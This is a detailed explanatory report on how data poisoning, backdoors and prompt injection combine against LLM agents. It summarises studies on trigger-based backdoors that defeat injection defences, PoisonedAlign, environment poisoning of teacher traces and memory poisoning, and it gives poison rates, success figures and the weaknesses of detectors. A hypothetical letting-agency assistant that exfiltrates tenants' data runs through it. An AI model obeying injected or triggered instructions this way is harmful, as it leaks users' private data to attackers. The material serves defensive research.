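# Combining poisoned training data, prompt injection and AI agents: how the attacks work and how to defend against them

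## Poisoned data, prompt injection and agents: what each is and how they combine

Data poisoning and prompt injection are two ways to make a language model behave as an attacker wants. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters examples in the model's training data. In prompt injection, text that the model reads while in use makes it follow the attacker's instructions, usually in place of its user's. Either attack can do more damage when the model runs as an agent, meaning that it works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a web browser or an email account. Besides giving a bad answer, as a chatbot would, a misled agent may change a record or send private files to a stranger.

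### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the examples. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it the same way on a far smaller set of good example answers. In preference training, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. To build an agent, developers often fine-tune the model further on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did.

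Each stage takes in material from people the developer does not know. NIST points out that some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys one of the domains can change what later downloaders receive. Fine-tuning and preference data may come from large pools of contributors. Many firms also start from a model that someone else trained, which may already be compromised.

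Poisoning that simply made a model worse would soon show up in testing. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, which may be a word, a topic, a date or some other circumstance. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker's aim as a rule under which the agent follows a malicious policy if its current observation contains the trigger, and its normal policy otherwise. The attacker needs the normal policy too, so that the model passes the developer's tests. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such a rule, because it rewards fitting the examples and the rule fits both the clean and the poisoned ones.

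The poison rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has poisoned. It depends on the size of the training set, so 100 poisoned examples make a rate of 1% in a set of 10,000 and 0.01% in a set of a million.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem, which engineers largely solved. When a website pasted a visitor's input into a database command, the database could run that input as part of the command. The solution was to pass the command and the input separately, so that the database never executes the input. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent solution, because a model only takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the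 user's request and a stranger's web page all arrive in that one sequence.

His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction sits in material that the model reads for someone else. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse".

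Developers try to restore the boundary between instructions and data with methods such as instruction-hierarchy training, which shows a model many examples in which it should obey its user or developer and disregard instructions found in data. This can work well against attacks the developers anticipated. But the model learns only a tendency, stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so other training data can undo it.

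### How an agent turns text into action

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps track of its state over many turns, carries out plans and changes its environment through tools. An agent runs in a loop, which *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes round by round. At the start of a round, the model receives a context containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of every available tool and the history of earlier rounds, and it generates text from this context. Surrounding software picks out the tool call, a structured request such as one to fetch a page or send an e-mail, and executes it. The software then adds the result to the context for the next round.

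A web page that the agent fetched in round three may still be in the model's context in round nine, next to the user's request, when the model generates a call to send a message. The damage an attacker can do depends on which calls the software will execute. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

### From separate attacks to combined ones

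Poisoning is the older subject, which Xu and colleagues trace to machine-learning research of the early 2010s. Prompt injection was named in 2022. In 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chat service and on applications they had built around GPT-4. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker plants text on a page and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery, such as an e-mail sent to an assistant that will process it. The first backdoored agents appeared in 2024, including BadAgent, a fine-tuned agent that misused its tools when it encountered a trigger. In October 2025, two research groups published experiments that deliberately combined poisoning with prompt injection, and most of what follows comes from their work.

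A hypothetical letting agency can illustrate the combinations. It uses an assistant that sorts the office inbox, looks things up on the web and sends replies. The inbox contains tenants' bank details and copies of their passports. The agency bought the assistant from a vendor that had fine-tuned an openly available model. Greshake and colleagues foresaw attacks on this kind of assistant, which reads e-mail, has access to personal data and can send messages.

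Suppose an attacker e-mails the agency a quotation for roof repairs that contains an injected instruction asking for the tenants' details. The vendor has used instruction-hierarchy training, and the assistant ignores the instruction. The attacker then has three ways to bring in poisoned data.

**A backdoor can make the model obey injected instructions.** The vendor's fine-tuning set included a public dataset to which the attacker had contributed. The model learned from the attacker's few examples to carry out any instruction that comes with a certain trigger. The attacker sends the quotation again, this time with the trigger, and the assistant complies. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's goal formally. An input consists of the user's instruction and some data. If the data contains both the trigger and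 an injected instruction, the model should respond to the injected instruction; otherwise it should respond to the user's. The attacker wants this to hold whatever defences the developer adds.

Because of that second clause, a model that met the goal exactly would resist every injection that lacked the trigger, and so would pass a vendor's ordinary prompt-injection test. The attacker can also ask for bank details in one message and something else in the next, because the backdoor fixes only the model's readiness to obey, not the instruction. Chen and colleagues tested models that answer in text, without tools. Their results support the claim that the model obeys, but experiments on agents have to show whether the e-mail is actually sent.

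**Injected instructions that become training data.** The attacker has no access to the vendor's dataset. To save the cost of human demonstrations, the vendor lets a strong "teacher" agent practise on live websites and a test mailbox, records its traces and fine-tunes a cheaper model on them. One of the sites, a directory of tradespeople, belongs to the attacker and contains an injected instruction to send the contents of a file to an outside address. The teacher finds the plumber it was looking for and also follows the instruction. The trace shows a completed task, so the vendor's quality filter may well keep it. From this trace and others like it, the assistant that the agency later buys has learned to send the file as part of the job when such text is on the page.

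Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. Unlike an ordinary injection, which ends with the session, this one passes into the weights of another model, which may run in many offices. The attack works only if the teacher model follows the injected instructions, enough of the resulting traces survive filtering, and the finished agent encounters the trigger text again.

**A trigger that sets off a tool call.** Suppose the assistant has a backdoor tied to one action. The backdoor might have come from poisoned traces, the model the vendor started with or the directory site. An innocuous phrase in an e-mail footer can set it off. When the agency asks for a reply to that e-mail, the assistant writes one but also makes a tool call that exfiltrates tenant data, meaning that it moves the data to a place the attacker can read. A filter that looks for injected instructions is likely to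 miss the trigger, because the text need not contain an instruction.

That concealment makes the attack less flexible. Training fixes what the agent will do, and the call must match a tool that the deployed agent has. Boisvert and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows the format of the agent's observations and the actions available to it, but not its weights. The attacker can also train the agent to take some detail from the text, such as an address to write to, so that the text does more than trigger the action. The more the text determines the action, the closer this attack comes to the backdoor that makes a model obey.

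The combinations can also occur in sequence. An attacker could plant a behaviour through environment poisoning and use it later through either of the other two, so a single campaign might begin on the directory site and end months later with the e-mail footer.

Each ingredient adds something the others lack. Poisoned data makes the attack persistent. Restarting the assistant or clearing its conversation doesn't remove the fault, every copy of the model has it, and NIST cites research in which backdoors survived a later user's own fine-tuning. The text the assistant reads during the attack lets the attacker choose the moment and the victim, by sending the message to a particular inbox. A backdoor that reacts to a date or a common topic gives the attacker much less control over either. Tools let the assistant act outside the conversation. If the letting agency's assistant could only draft replies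 for a person to send, the same backdoor would leave the data in a draft, where somebody might notice it.

### Poisoned memory, knowledge bases and tool descriptions

The word "poisoning" also covers several attacks that involve no training. The difference matters most when someone has to clean up afterwards.

| What the attacker poisons | How it affects the agent | Model weights | What removes it |
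|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Through what the model has learned | Changed | Retraining or replacing the model |
| Memory: notes the agent keeps between sessions | A later task brings the note back into the context | Unchanged | Deleting the note |
| Knowledge base: documents the agent searches | A matching query retrieves the document | Unchanged | Deleting the document |
| Tool description: the provider's account of what a tool does | The text sits in the context whenever the tool is on offer | Unchanged | Correcting or removing the tool |

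The best-known attack on memory and knowledge bases is *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). It plants a few malicious demonstrations among the records an agent consults, and a trigger in the user's request causes the agent to retrieve them. In tests on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, the search retrieved a malicious record in 82% of cases and the attack succeeded end to end in 63%, with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned. The attacker needs write access to the records, and the trigger must appear in the user's own request, which is hard to arrange when the user is the victim. *AgentPoison* calls this a backdoor attack, although the model itself never changes. This report uses "backdoor" only for something planted in the model.

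An agent's memory can make a prompt injection persist, much as a backdoor does. In the formal set-up of *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, a poisoned tool result enters the record of one session, the agent's memory system stores part of that record, and a later session retrieves it. The letting agency's assistant could go wrong on Thursday because of a page it read on Monday. Poisoned tool descriptions work more directly. Zhou and colleagues class them as a form of indirect prompt injection, since the agent reads the description as part of its context.

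Reviewers of the field make the same distinction. Chu separates attacks whose payload sits in weights or training data from those that persist through a write to memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 attacks from 98 sources, with separate classes for backdoors, memory and knowledge-base poisoning, and attacks on tools. All 19 backdoor attacks waited for a trigger, which is partly a matter of definition, and 31 of the 34 memory and knowledge-base attacks waited until the agent retrieved the planted material. The boundaries between classes are less clear than the table suggests. When two coders had independently recorded the same attack, they agreed on its class 79% of the time. A vendor who trains on traces from an agent with a poisoned memory may also carry the attacker's material into the weights.

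### How experimenters measure success

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's chosen action occurs. Task success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes as its user wanted. Suppose a tester gives the letting agency's assistant 100 ordinary tasks and it completes 88, for a task success rate of 88%. The tester then runs 50 tasks with the trigger present, and the assistant sends out tenant data in 46 of them, for an attack success rate of 92%. If it also completes the user's task in 43 of those 50, its task success rate is 86%, close enough to the usual 88% that the agency would have little reason to suspect anything. Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy when both rates are high.

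Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same event. Chen and colleagues record a success when the answer to the injected instruction appears in the model's output, while Boisvert and colleagues require a tool call that sends data to the attacker's address. A low rate can also mislead when an attacker can make many attempts. At a 2% success rate per e-mail, 50 independent e-mails would give the attacker about a 64% chance of at least one success.

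Evaluating a detector also requires its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector catches 40 of the 50 triggered tasks and also flags 30 of 1,000 harmless e-mails. It finds 80% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3%. If the agency receives 2,000 e-mails a day and one of them is an attack, the staff will face about 60 false alarms a day and at most one real one. Published results can be much worse. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It flagged every malicious case, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on one of their two benchmarks and all of them on the other.

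## How a backdoor makes a model obey instructions hidden in text

The attacker who e-mails the letting agency wants its assistant to obey injected instructions that come with the trigger and otherwise to obey the user. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the attacker can add a small number of examples to the dataset used for supervised fine-tuning but does not control the training itself or the finished system. The developer then trains the model further to resist prompt injection, and Chen and colleagues tested whether it would still obey triggered instructions afterwards.

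### Why the poisoned examples look harmless

A poisoned example in this attack contains two requests, and the trigger marks one of them. The answer supplied for training responds to the marked request and ignores the other. Both requests can be harmless, such as trivia questions, and the answer can be correct. Someone screening the dataset for phishing links, stolen data or abuse would find none, because the attacker doesn't use a malicious instruction until after training. Few people would read 100,000 examples closely enough to wonder why one of the requests went unanswered.

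The trigger marks a different request in each poisoned example. A model can fit them all with one short rule, to answer whatever the trigger marks, instead of memorising each case. The model already knows how to follow instructions, so the examples only have to teach it which one to follow. That is probably why the rule worked on requests that never appeared in training. In the tests, the trigger also worked inside a separate data section, although the poisoned examples had no such section.

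### Two defences that train a model to ignore injections

Chen and colleagues tested the backdoor against two forms of instruction-hierarchy training, StruQ and SecAlign. (Sizhe Chen led the work on both defences, while Yulin Chen led the backdoor study.)

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a model instructions and data through separate channels. A program in front of the model puts them in different sections, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any such markers from the data so that an outsider can't fake a boundary. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples in which a stray instruction sits in the data section and the correct answer ignores it. In the paper's tests, this defence cut the success rate of every hand-written injection to below 2%. It worked less well against GCG, an automated search that uses the model's gradients to find effective wording.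 GCG's success rate on a Llama model fell from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blame that gap on what StruQ rewards. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

StruQ loss = −log p(good answer | x)

where the good answer responds to the user. Making the good answer more likely does little to make any particular bad answer less likely, because a model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^L different replies of length L. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs, each with a good answer and a bad one that obeys the injection. It uses direct preference optimisation, a way of training on preferences without a separate model to score the answers:

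SecAlign loss = −log σ(β × [gain(good answer) − gain(bad answer)])

Here gain(y) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give answer y now than before this training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls as the gap between the two gains widens. Because both gains are relative to the starting model, the loss also discourages the model from drifting far from it.

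Hand-written injections never succeeded against SecAlign on two already instruction-tuned models. The strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. Sizhe Chen's group had trained the models on only simple injections, so the resistance extended well beyond the attacks in the training set.

### Why that training can leave the backdoor in place

Both losses are averages over the defence's training inputs, none of which contains the attacker's trigger. On these inputs, a model that follows the attacker's rule exactly answers the user and ignores the injection, so its loss is as low as that of an equally skilled model without the backdoor. The two models differ only on inputs that contain the trigger, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to lose the backdoor.

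It might still do so by accident, because the same weights produce both triggered and untriggered answers, and changing them to improve one kind may disturb the other. Only experiments can show how often this happens, but it seems to have happened in some of the results below.

The model a defence starts from also matters. Chen and colleagues used the poisoned model as SecAlign's reference, so the term in SecAlign's formula that limits drift keeps the defended model close to the poisoned one. A developer could easily end up in the same position, because the *SecAlign* paper recommends starting from a downloaded public instruction-tuned model. StruQ's original procedure starts from a base model with no instruction training. Chen and colleagues instead applied StruQ after the poisoned fine-tuning, so their results show how well it works as a later layer of protection, but not how well it works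 in the original order.

### Results on three small models

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on 100,000 examples each, of which 2,000 (2%) were poisoned. They then hardened the models with about 20,000 examples for StruQ or SecAlign, and compared injections containing the backdoor trigger with five ordinary kinds of injection.

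The evaluation used four tasks. The phishing task had 500 questions, accompanied by documents containing an injected instruction to include a phishing address in the reply. The advertising task had another 500 cases, in which the injected instruction was to advertise a named company. The general task injected 160 simple questions to test whether the backdoor worked better for some requests than others. In the last task, which had 208 cases, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a password and an order never to reveal it, and the injection tried to extract the password.

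The table gives attack success rates under SecAlign, the stronger defence on most of these tests. Each cell lists the rate for the most successful of the five ordinary attacks, then the rate for the backdoor.

| Task | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0% / 98.2% |
| Advertising | 1.8% / 100% | 1.8% / 50% | 1.4% / 100% |
| General questions | 0% / 99.4% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0% / 90.0% |
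| Password in system prompt | 9.6% / 60.6% | 55.8% / 63.5% | 11.5% / 59.1% |

Ordinary phishing injections succeeded at most 0.4% of the time against SecAlign, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that it had nearly solved the problem. With the trigger, the success rate rose to about 98%. StruQ let through more of the ordinary phishing attacks, up to 39% on Llama3, and the backdoor succeeded at least 96% of the time against it. Testing the model on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, would not have made the developer suspicious either, because the backdoor lowered scores by no more than half a percentage point.

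Chen and colleagues also tried three defences that add text to the prompt, such as a reminder not to follow instructions in the data. The backdoor succeeded in every phishing case against all three. On Llama3, the reminder raised the success rate of the simplest ordinary attack from 26% to 71%.

The backdoor helps an attacker most when the developer has defended the model well. With no defence, the best phishing attacks without a backdoor already succeeded every time on Qwen2 and Llama3, so adding one could not raise the success rate.

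Users could notice the attack because a triggered reply rarely answers their question. When Chen and colleagues ran the general task without defences, fewer than 1% of triggered replies did so. With the ordinary attack that suppressed answers most often, 6% to 21% of replies still answered the question, depending on the model. If the letting agency asked for a summary of a quotation and got an unrelated web address, somebody would probably notice, but that would help less if the harm was done before anyone read the reply. The attack would not count as stealthy by the standard of Boisvert and colleagues, which also requires the user's task to succeed.

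### Where the attack was weaker

**Fewer poisoned examples.** Cutting the poison rate from 2% to 0.5% made no significant difference to the attack's success in a phishing test on Qwen2. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, success fell to about 70% without a defence and about 7% with StruQ. So defence training can suppress a weakly learned backdoor even though the trigger never appears in the defence's training data. A test of one model on one task is not enough to establish 0.1% as a safe level. The later section on judging an attacker's chances covers how much poison other attacks have needed.

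When the injected instruction asked Mistral for an advertisement, SecAlign halved the backdoor's success rate, to 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of SecAlign's training examples resembled requests for advertisements, and that something about Mistral also contributed. If the first explanation is right, SecAlign can weaken the backdoor for the kinds of request in its training examples, but an attacker could still make other kinds of request.

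In a single illustrative example, the backdoored Qwen2 obeyed a triggered instruction to open its reply with an insult, while the backdoored Llama3 refused. The authors think Llama3 may have had some safety training during pretraining that the backdoor left intact. This protection is narrow because models refuse requests that look harmful, and a request to send a file to an address may look like routine office work.

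**Leaks from the system prompt.** The password task is the closest of the four to the theft of private data, and the backdoor was less reliable here. It succeeded in 59% to 64% of cases under SecAlign and 74% to 89% under StruQ. On Mistral with SecAlign, all five ordinary attacks succeeded in more than half of cases, with the best at 55.8%. The backdoor's 63.5% is only about eight points higher, so most of that leakage came from a defence that was already failing without the backdoor. On Qwen2 and Llama3, the backdoor raised the success rate by roughly 50 points over the best ordinary attack, which is much better evidence that it caused the leak.

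The passwords in this test were in the model's context, where any sufficiently persuasive request might extract them. Developers can prevent this kind of theft by keeping secrets out of the system prompt, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Filtering the data and mixing the weights

Chen and colleagues also tried to find or remove the backdoor. They began with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some filters discard the training examples with the highest perplexity, on the theory that a strange trigger will stand out. But the poisoned examples had lower perplexity on average than the clean ones on all three models. On Llama3, the averages were 1.93 for poisoned examples and 2.96 for clean ones, so the filter would have tended to discard clean examples first. Another method removes a suspected trigger and checks whether perplexity drops. Here it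 dropped only from 1.93 to 1.90, too little to be much use.

Weight mixing worked better in some cases. The defender replaces part of the suspect model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. This eliminated the phishing attack on Llama3, but the attack still succeeded 37% of the time on Mistral and 71% on Qwen2. The advertising attack still succeeded 50% of the time on Llama3 and more than 90% on the other two. The defender also needs a trustworthy copy of the original model, so a firm that downloaded only the fine-tuned version would have to obtain one.

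### PoisonedAlign: a weakness that needs no special trigger

An attacker may prefer not to depend on a secret trigger. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024) describes PoisonedAlign, a method that makes a model more susceptible to prompt injection in general.

The attacker poisons preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Each poisoned example contains a user's request followed by an injected request, and marks the answer to the injected request as the better one. SecAlign, a defense, does the reverse and trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's request. Because the poisoned examples follow the general pattern of an injection, with some transitional text and then a new request, the attacker doesn't need to reuse one fixed phrase. Any injection that roughly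 follows this pattern can exploit the resulting weakness, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarising. They used each task both as the user's task and as the injected one, which gave 49 pairings. They took 1,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, added poisoned examples equal to 10% of that number, and trained four open models on the result. They then compared each model with a copy trained only on the clean examples.

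Their headline result is an average rise in attack success of 0.33 for Llama-3-8b-Instruct, from 0.37 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the largest of eight results, and the smallest was 0.06, for Falcon-7b-instruct. The 0.33 also depends on a strict measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the model does the injected task correctly and fails to do the user's task. On a looser measure that ignores the user's task, the same model's score rose by 0.15, from 0.56 to 0.71. Nearly half of the 0.33 therefore comes from additional injections that worked, and the rest comes from cases where the model used to do both tasks and now does only the attacker's.

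The scores behind these averages varied widely between pairings of user task and injected task. With the other preference dataset, clean training left the model almost immune when the user asked it to judge whether one sentence followed from another and the injection asked for sentiment analysis. The attack scored 0.02 on the strict measure, and poisoning raised that to 0.94. When the injected task was summarising, most scores were close to 0.3 after poisoning, and several had hardly changed.

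Shao and colleagues also adapted an earlier attack that only swaps the preferred and rejected answers in selected examples. It changed the strict measure by just 0.01, while PoisonedAlign raised it by 0.27 on the same model and dataset. The poisoned examples have to show the model an injection that succeeds. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed little in most cases, so a test of general ability would probably miss the poisoning.

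The two attacks fail in different circumstances. Chen and colleagues' backdoor resists defence training because the trigger is absent from that training, but the attacker has to get the trigger into whatever the victim's model reads. PoisonedAlign needs no trigger, but it weakens the model against ordinary injections. Ordinary prompt-injection tests measure that weakness, and SecAlign trains a model to resist such injections, so applying SecAlign after the poisoning might well undo much of the effect. Shao and colleagues tested no injection-specific defence and describe testing one as an important next step.

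### Two detectors that look for a different kind of backdoor

Shao and colleagues did test two backdoor detectors, BEAT and BAIT. Both had impressive results on the attacks for which their designers built them.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed BEAT to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor and switch off a model's refusals. They describe it in *Probe before You Talk*. The defender chooses a harmful request, called a probe, that the model reliably refuses. BEAT joins each new input to the probe, samples several replies and measures how far they differ from the replies to the probe alone. If the input contains a trigger that disables refusal, the model starts to comply with the probe and the distance grows. BEAT flags the input when the distance exceeds a threshold. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights.

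Yi and colleagues reported an average AUROC above 99.6% for BEAT. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing would give 50%. On a model poisoned through preference training, BEAT caught 98% to 100% of injections in the most elaborate of Shao and colleagues' five styles, with a false-positive rate of 5%. It caught 12% to 16% of injections in the plainest style, and none of them on a model poisoned through supervised fine-tuning.

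BEAT also caught 68% to 81% of the elaborate injections on the original Llama model, which nobody had poisoned, so it was apparently reacting largely to the wording of the injection. It could still help block attacks, but the letting agency couldn't tell from an alarm whether its model had a backdoor.

BEAT also did badly in an independent test on backdoors that disable refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five model configurations. BEAT found a signal on only one, where it caught 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-positive rate, fewer than random flagging would catch. On the other four it did no better than chance. According to the paper, BEAT's signal is reversed on base models without safety training. The trigger made these models more likely to refuse the probe, and clean inputs changed their replies to the probe more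 than triggered inputs did. These conditions were harder than BEAT's designers had assumed. But Chen and colleagues' backdoor may also fall outside those assumptions, since it changes which instruction the model follows, and Llama3 still refused at least one harmful request.

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, checks a model for backdoors before anyone deploys it. It looks for backdoors that make the model produce the same sentence whatever the user asks. Training on that sentence links its words so strongly that the model, given the first token, can produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of about 20 harmless prompts and looks for a continuation that stays the same across all of them. It scores the model from 0 to 1 and treats anything above 0.9 as a sign of a backdoor.

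Across 153 models, BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted competing methods. It also came first in the language-model round of TrojAI, a long-running competition to detect backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the backdoors in this evaluation as having fixed target sentences, many of them 5 to 20 words long.

PoisonedAlign has no such sentence. After preference training, BAIT gave the clean model a score of 0.9802 and the poisoned one 0.9798. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 0.9457 and 0.9458. All four exceed the threshold, so BAIT would have flagged the clean models as well as the poisoned ones. BAIT can also miss backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested it on clean models and on models with a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, and BAIT flagged none of them.

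BAIT would probably struggle with Chen and colleagues' backdoor for the same reason it struggled with PoisonedAlign. The planted rule makes the model's reply change with each injected instruction, so there is no constant text to recover. Neither detector's original paper nor Shao and colleagues' tests include results on that backdoor.

### From small text models to agents

Neither attack study gave a model any tools. The largest models Chen and colleagues used had 8 billion weights, which they attributed to limited resources. Shao and colleagues used open models of similar size, but also poisoned GPT-4o mini through a commercial fine-tuning service, which raised its score on the strict measure by 0.17 to 0.20. This shows that the method can work on a closed model if the attacker's data gets into its fine-tuning set. But GPT-4o mini was a small, inexpensive model even in 2024, so neither study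 provides much direct evidence about frontier models.

Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models might learn the attacker's rule more easily because they follow instructions better. This may explain why Llama-3 and Gemma were more vulnerable than the two weaker open models they tested. But the four models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

It is just as uncertain whether results on text carry over to agents that use tools. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original SecAlign recipe to a Llama model with 70 billion weights and found that it made the model a worse agent. On a web-navigation benchmark, the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 62% to 46%. Part of the cause was that SecAlign had always placed the practice injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever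 instruction came last, which in an agent's context was sometimes the user's own request.

Their revised recipe varies the position of the injection and uses example answers generated by the model itself. With it, the agent completed 59.5% of the harmless web tasks, and no injection in that benchmark achieved the attacker's final goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as e-mail, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%.

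These tests cover agents, which the backdoor studies did not, but they don't include a backdoored model. Meta-SecAlign's threat model assumes that the model provider is trustworthy. If the starting model were poisoned, its example answers would probably still be normal, because the recipe doesn't include the trigger when the model writes them.

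## How hidden instructions get into an agent's training data

Environment poisoning exploits the common practice of fine-tuning a cheaper model, the student, on traces from a stronger one, the teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), for example, trained students with 8 and 32 billion weights on traces from four teachers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

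### What a student learns from a trace

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines a trace as a system message s, a task description u and a series of steps. Each step pairs an action a, such as a tool call, with the observation o that came back, such as the text of a web page:

trace = (s, u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T))

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the student receives the trace up to step t, and training makes the teacher's next action more likely:

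loss = −Σ log p(a_t | s, u and all steps before t)

Observations usually serve only as context during training. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), for example, only the teacher's actions are training targets. If a page contains an injected instruction, a student trained this way learns what to do after reading it, rather than how to write such instructions.

A student may train on a teacher's traces months after the teacher produced them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that this gap lets developers filter, rebalance and reuse the traces. They can catch a bad trace before training, but one they miss can end up in the training data of several students.

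### From one contaminated page to a learned behaviour

In the letting agency example, the teacher's trace from the directory of tradespeople might contain four actions. The teacher searches the web (a₀), opens the directory (a₁) and gets back a page with the injected instruction to send a file (o₁). It sends the file (a₂), then goes back to the page and reports the plumber's number (a₃). Only sending the file was wrong, but a filter that checks only whether the teacher found a plumber will keep all four actions. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin likewise explain in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* that the malicious step counts as valid training data because the teacher completes its main task.

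During fine-tuning, the loss includes the term −log p(a₂ | …, o₁), where o₁ is the page the agent read and a₂ is the action of sending a file. Training therefore makes the model more likely to send a file after reading a similar page. A few traces with this sequence among thousands may be enough to teach the model this behavior.

*RAISED* (2026) uses almost the same arrangement as a defence. It inserts injections into the tool results of 10,000 stored traces, but the training target is what the model would have done without them. The student learns to carry on with its task despite the injection, much as SecAlign teaches a text model to do. Whether a contaminated trace does harm therefore depends on the action that follows the injection. A vendor that found the plumber trace could in principle repair it by replacing a₂.

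Some ways of collecting traces give an attacker more openings than others. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a student model starts the task and a teacher model takes over partway, reading the student's history and working in the same sandbox. A page the student opened could therefore mislead the teacher. Developers have more control over what the teacher reads if they collect traces in a closed container rather than on live websites.

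### Three threat models and two benchmarks

Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested environment poisoning along with two simpler routes. They presented the work at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026, and the figures below come from the version of March 2026. Each route has its own threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do:

- **Direct poisoning.** The attacker adds poisoned traces to the fine-tuning dataset.
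- **A backdoored base model.** The attacker publishes a useful model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- **Environment poisoning.** The attacker controls a website or tool that the teacher uses while collecting traces.

τ-Bench, one of the two benchmarks, simulates customer service. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up accounts and change orders. The attacker wants the agent to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. In the other benchmark, WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on simulated websites, reading each page as a text outline. Here the attacker wants to obtain the user's goal, meaning the task the user typed in. That task may reveal nothing more sensitive than an order number, but the ServiceNow article gives the example of a product manager who includes confidential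 financial projections in his request.

The students were mainly Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The experiments used no live systems or real users' data. The researchers gave the web agent an extra action that let it send data to any address, which they considered natural for such an agent. An agent without that action would need another way to leak the goal.

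### How many poisoned traces the direct attack needed

For τ-Bench, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 500 retail tasks ten times each, and the researchers kept 4,000 successful traces. To poison a trace, they put a harmless-looking trigger in a tool's result and added the malicious call immediately after it. For WebArena, they used an existing dataset of about 45,000 pairs of observations and actions. They copied some of the pairs, added a trigger to each copy and replaced its action with one that leaked data. They kept the originals in the dataset, so the student model trained on the same pages with and without the trigger.

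| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Lowest number with any success |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The counts for the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because an example is a whole conversation on τ-Bench and a single step on WebArena. On τ-Bench, the attack went from almost never working to almost always working with 20 additional traces. A jump that steep could easily occur at a different count with another model, trigger or training run, so 80 traces isn't a safe limit. The ServiceNow article's headline figure, over 80% success from 2% of the traces, fits the WebArena results but not the τ-Bench ones.

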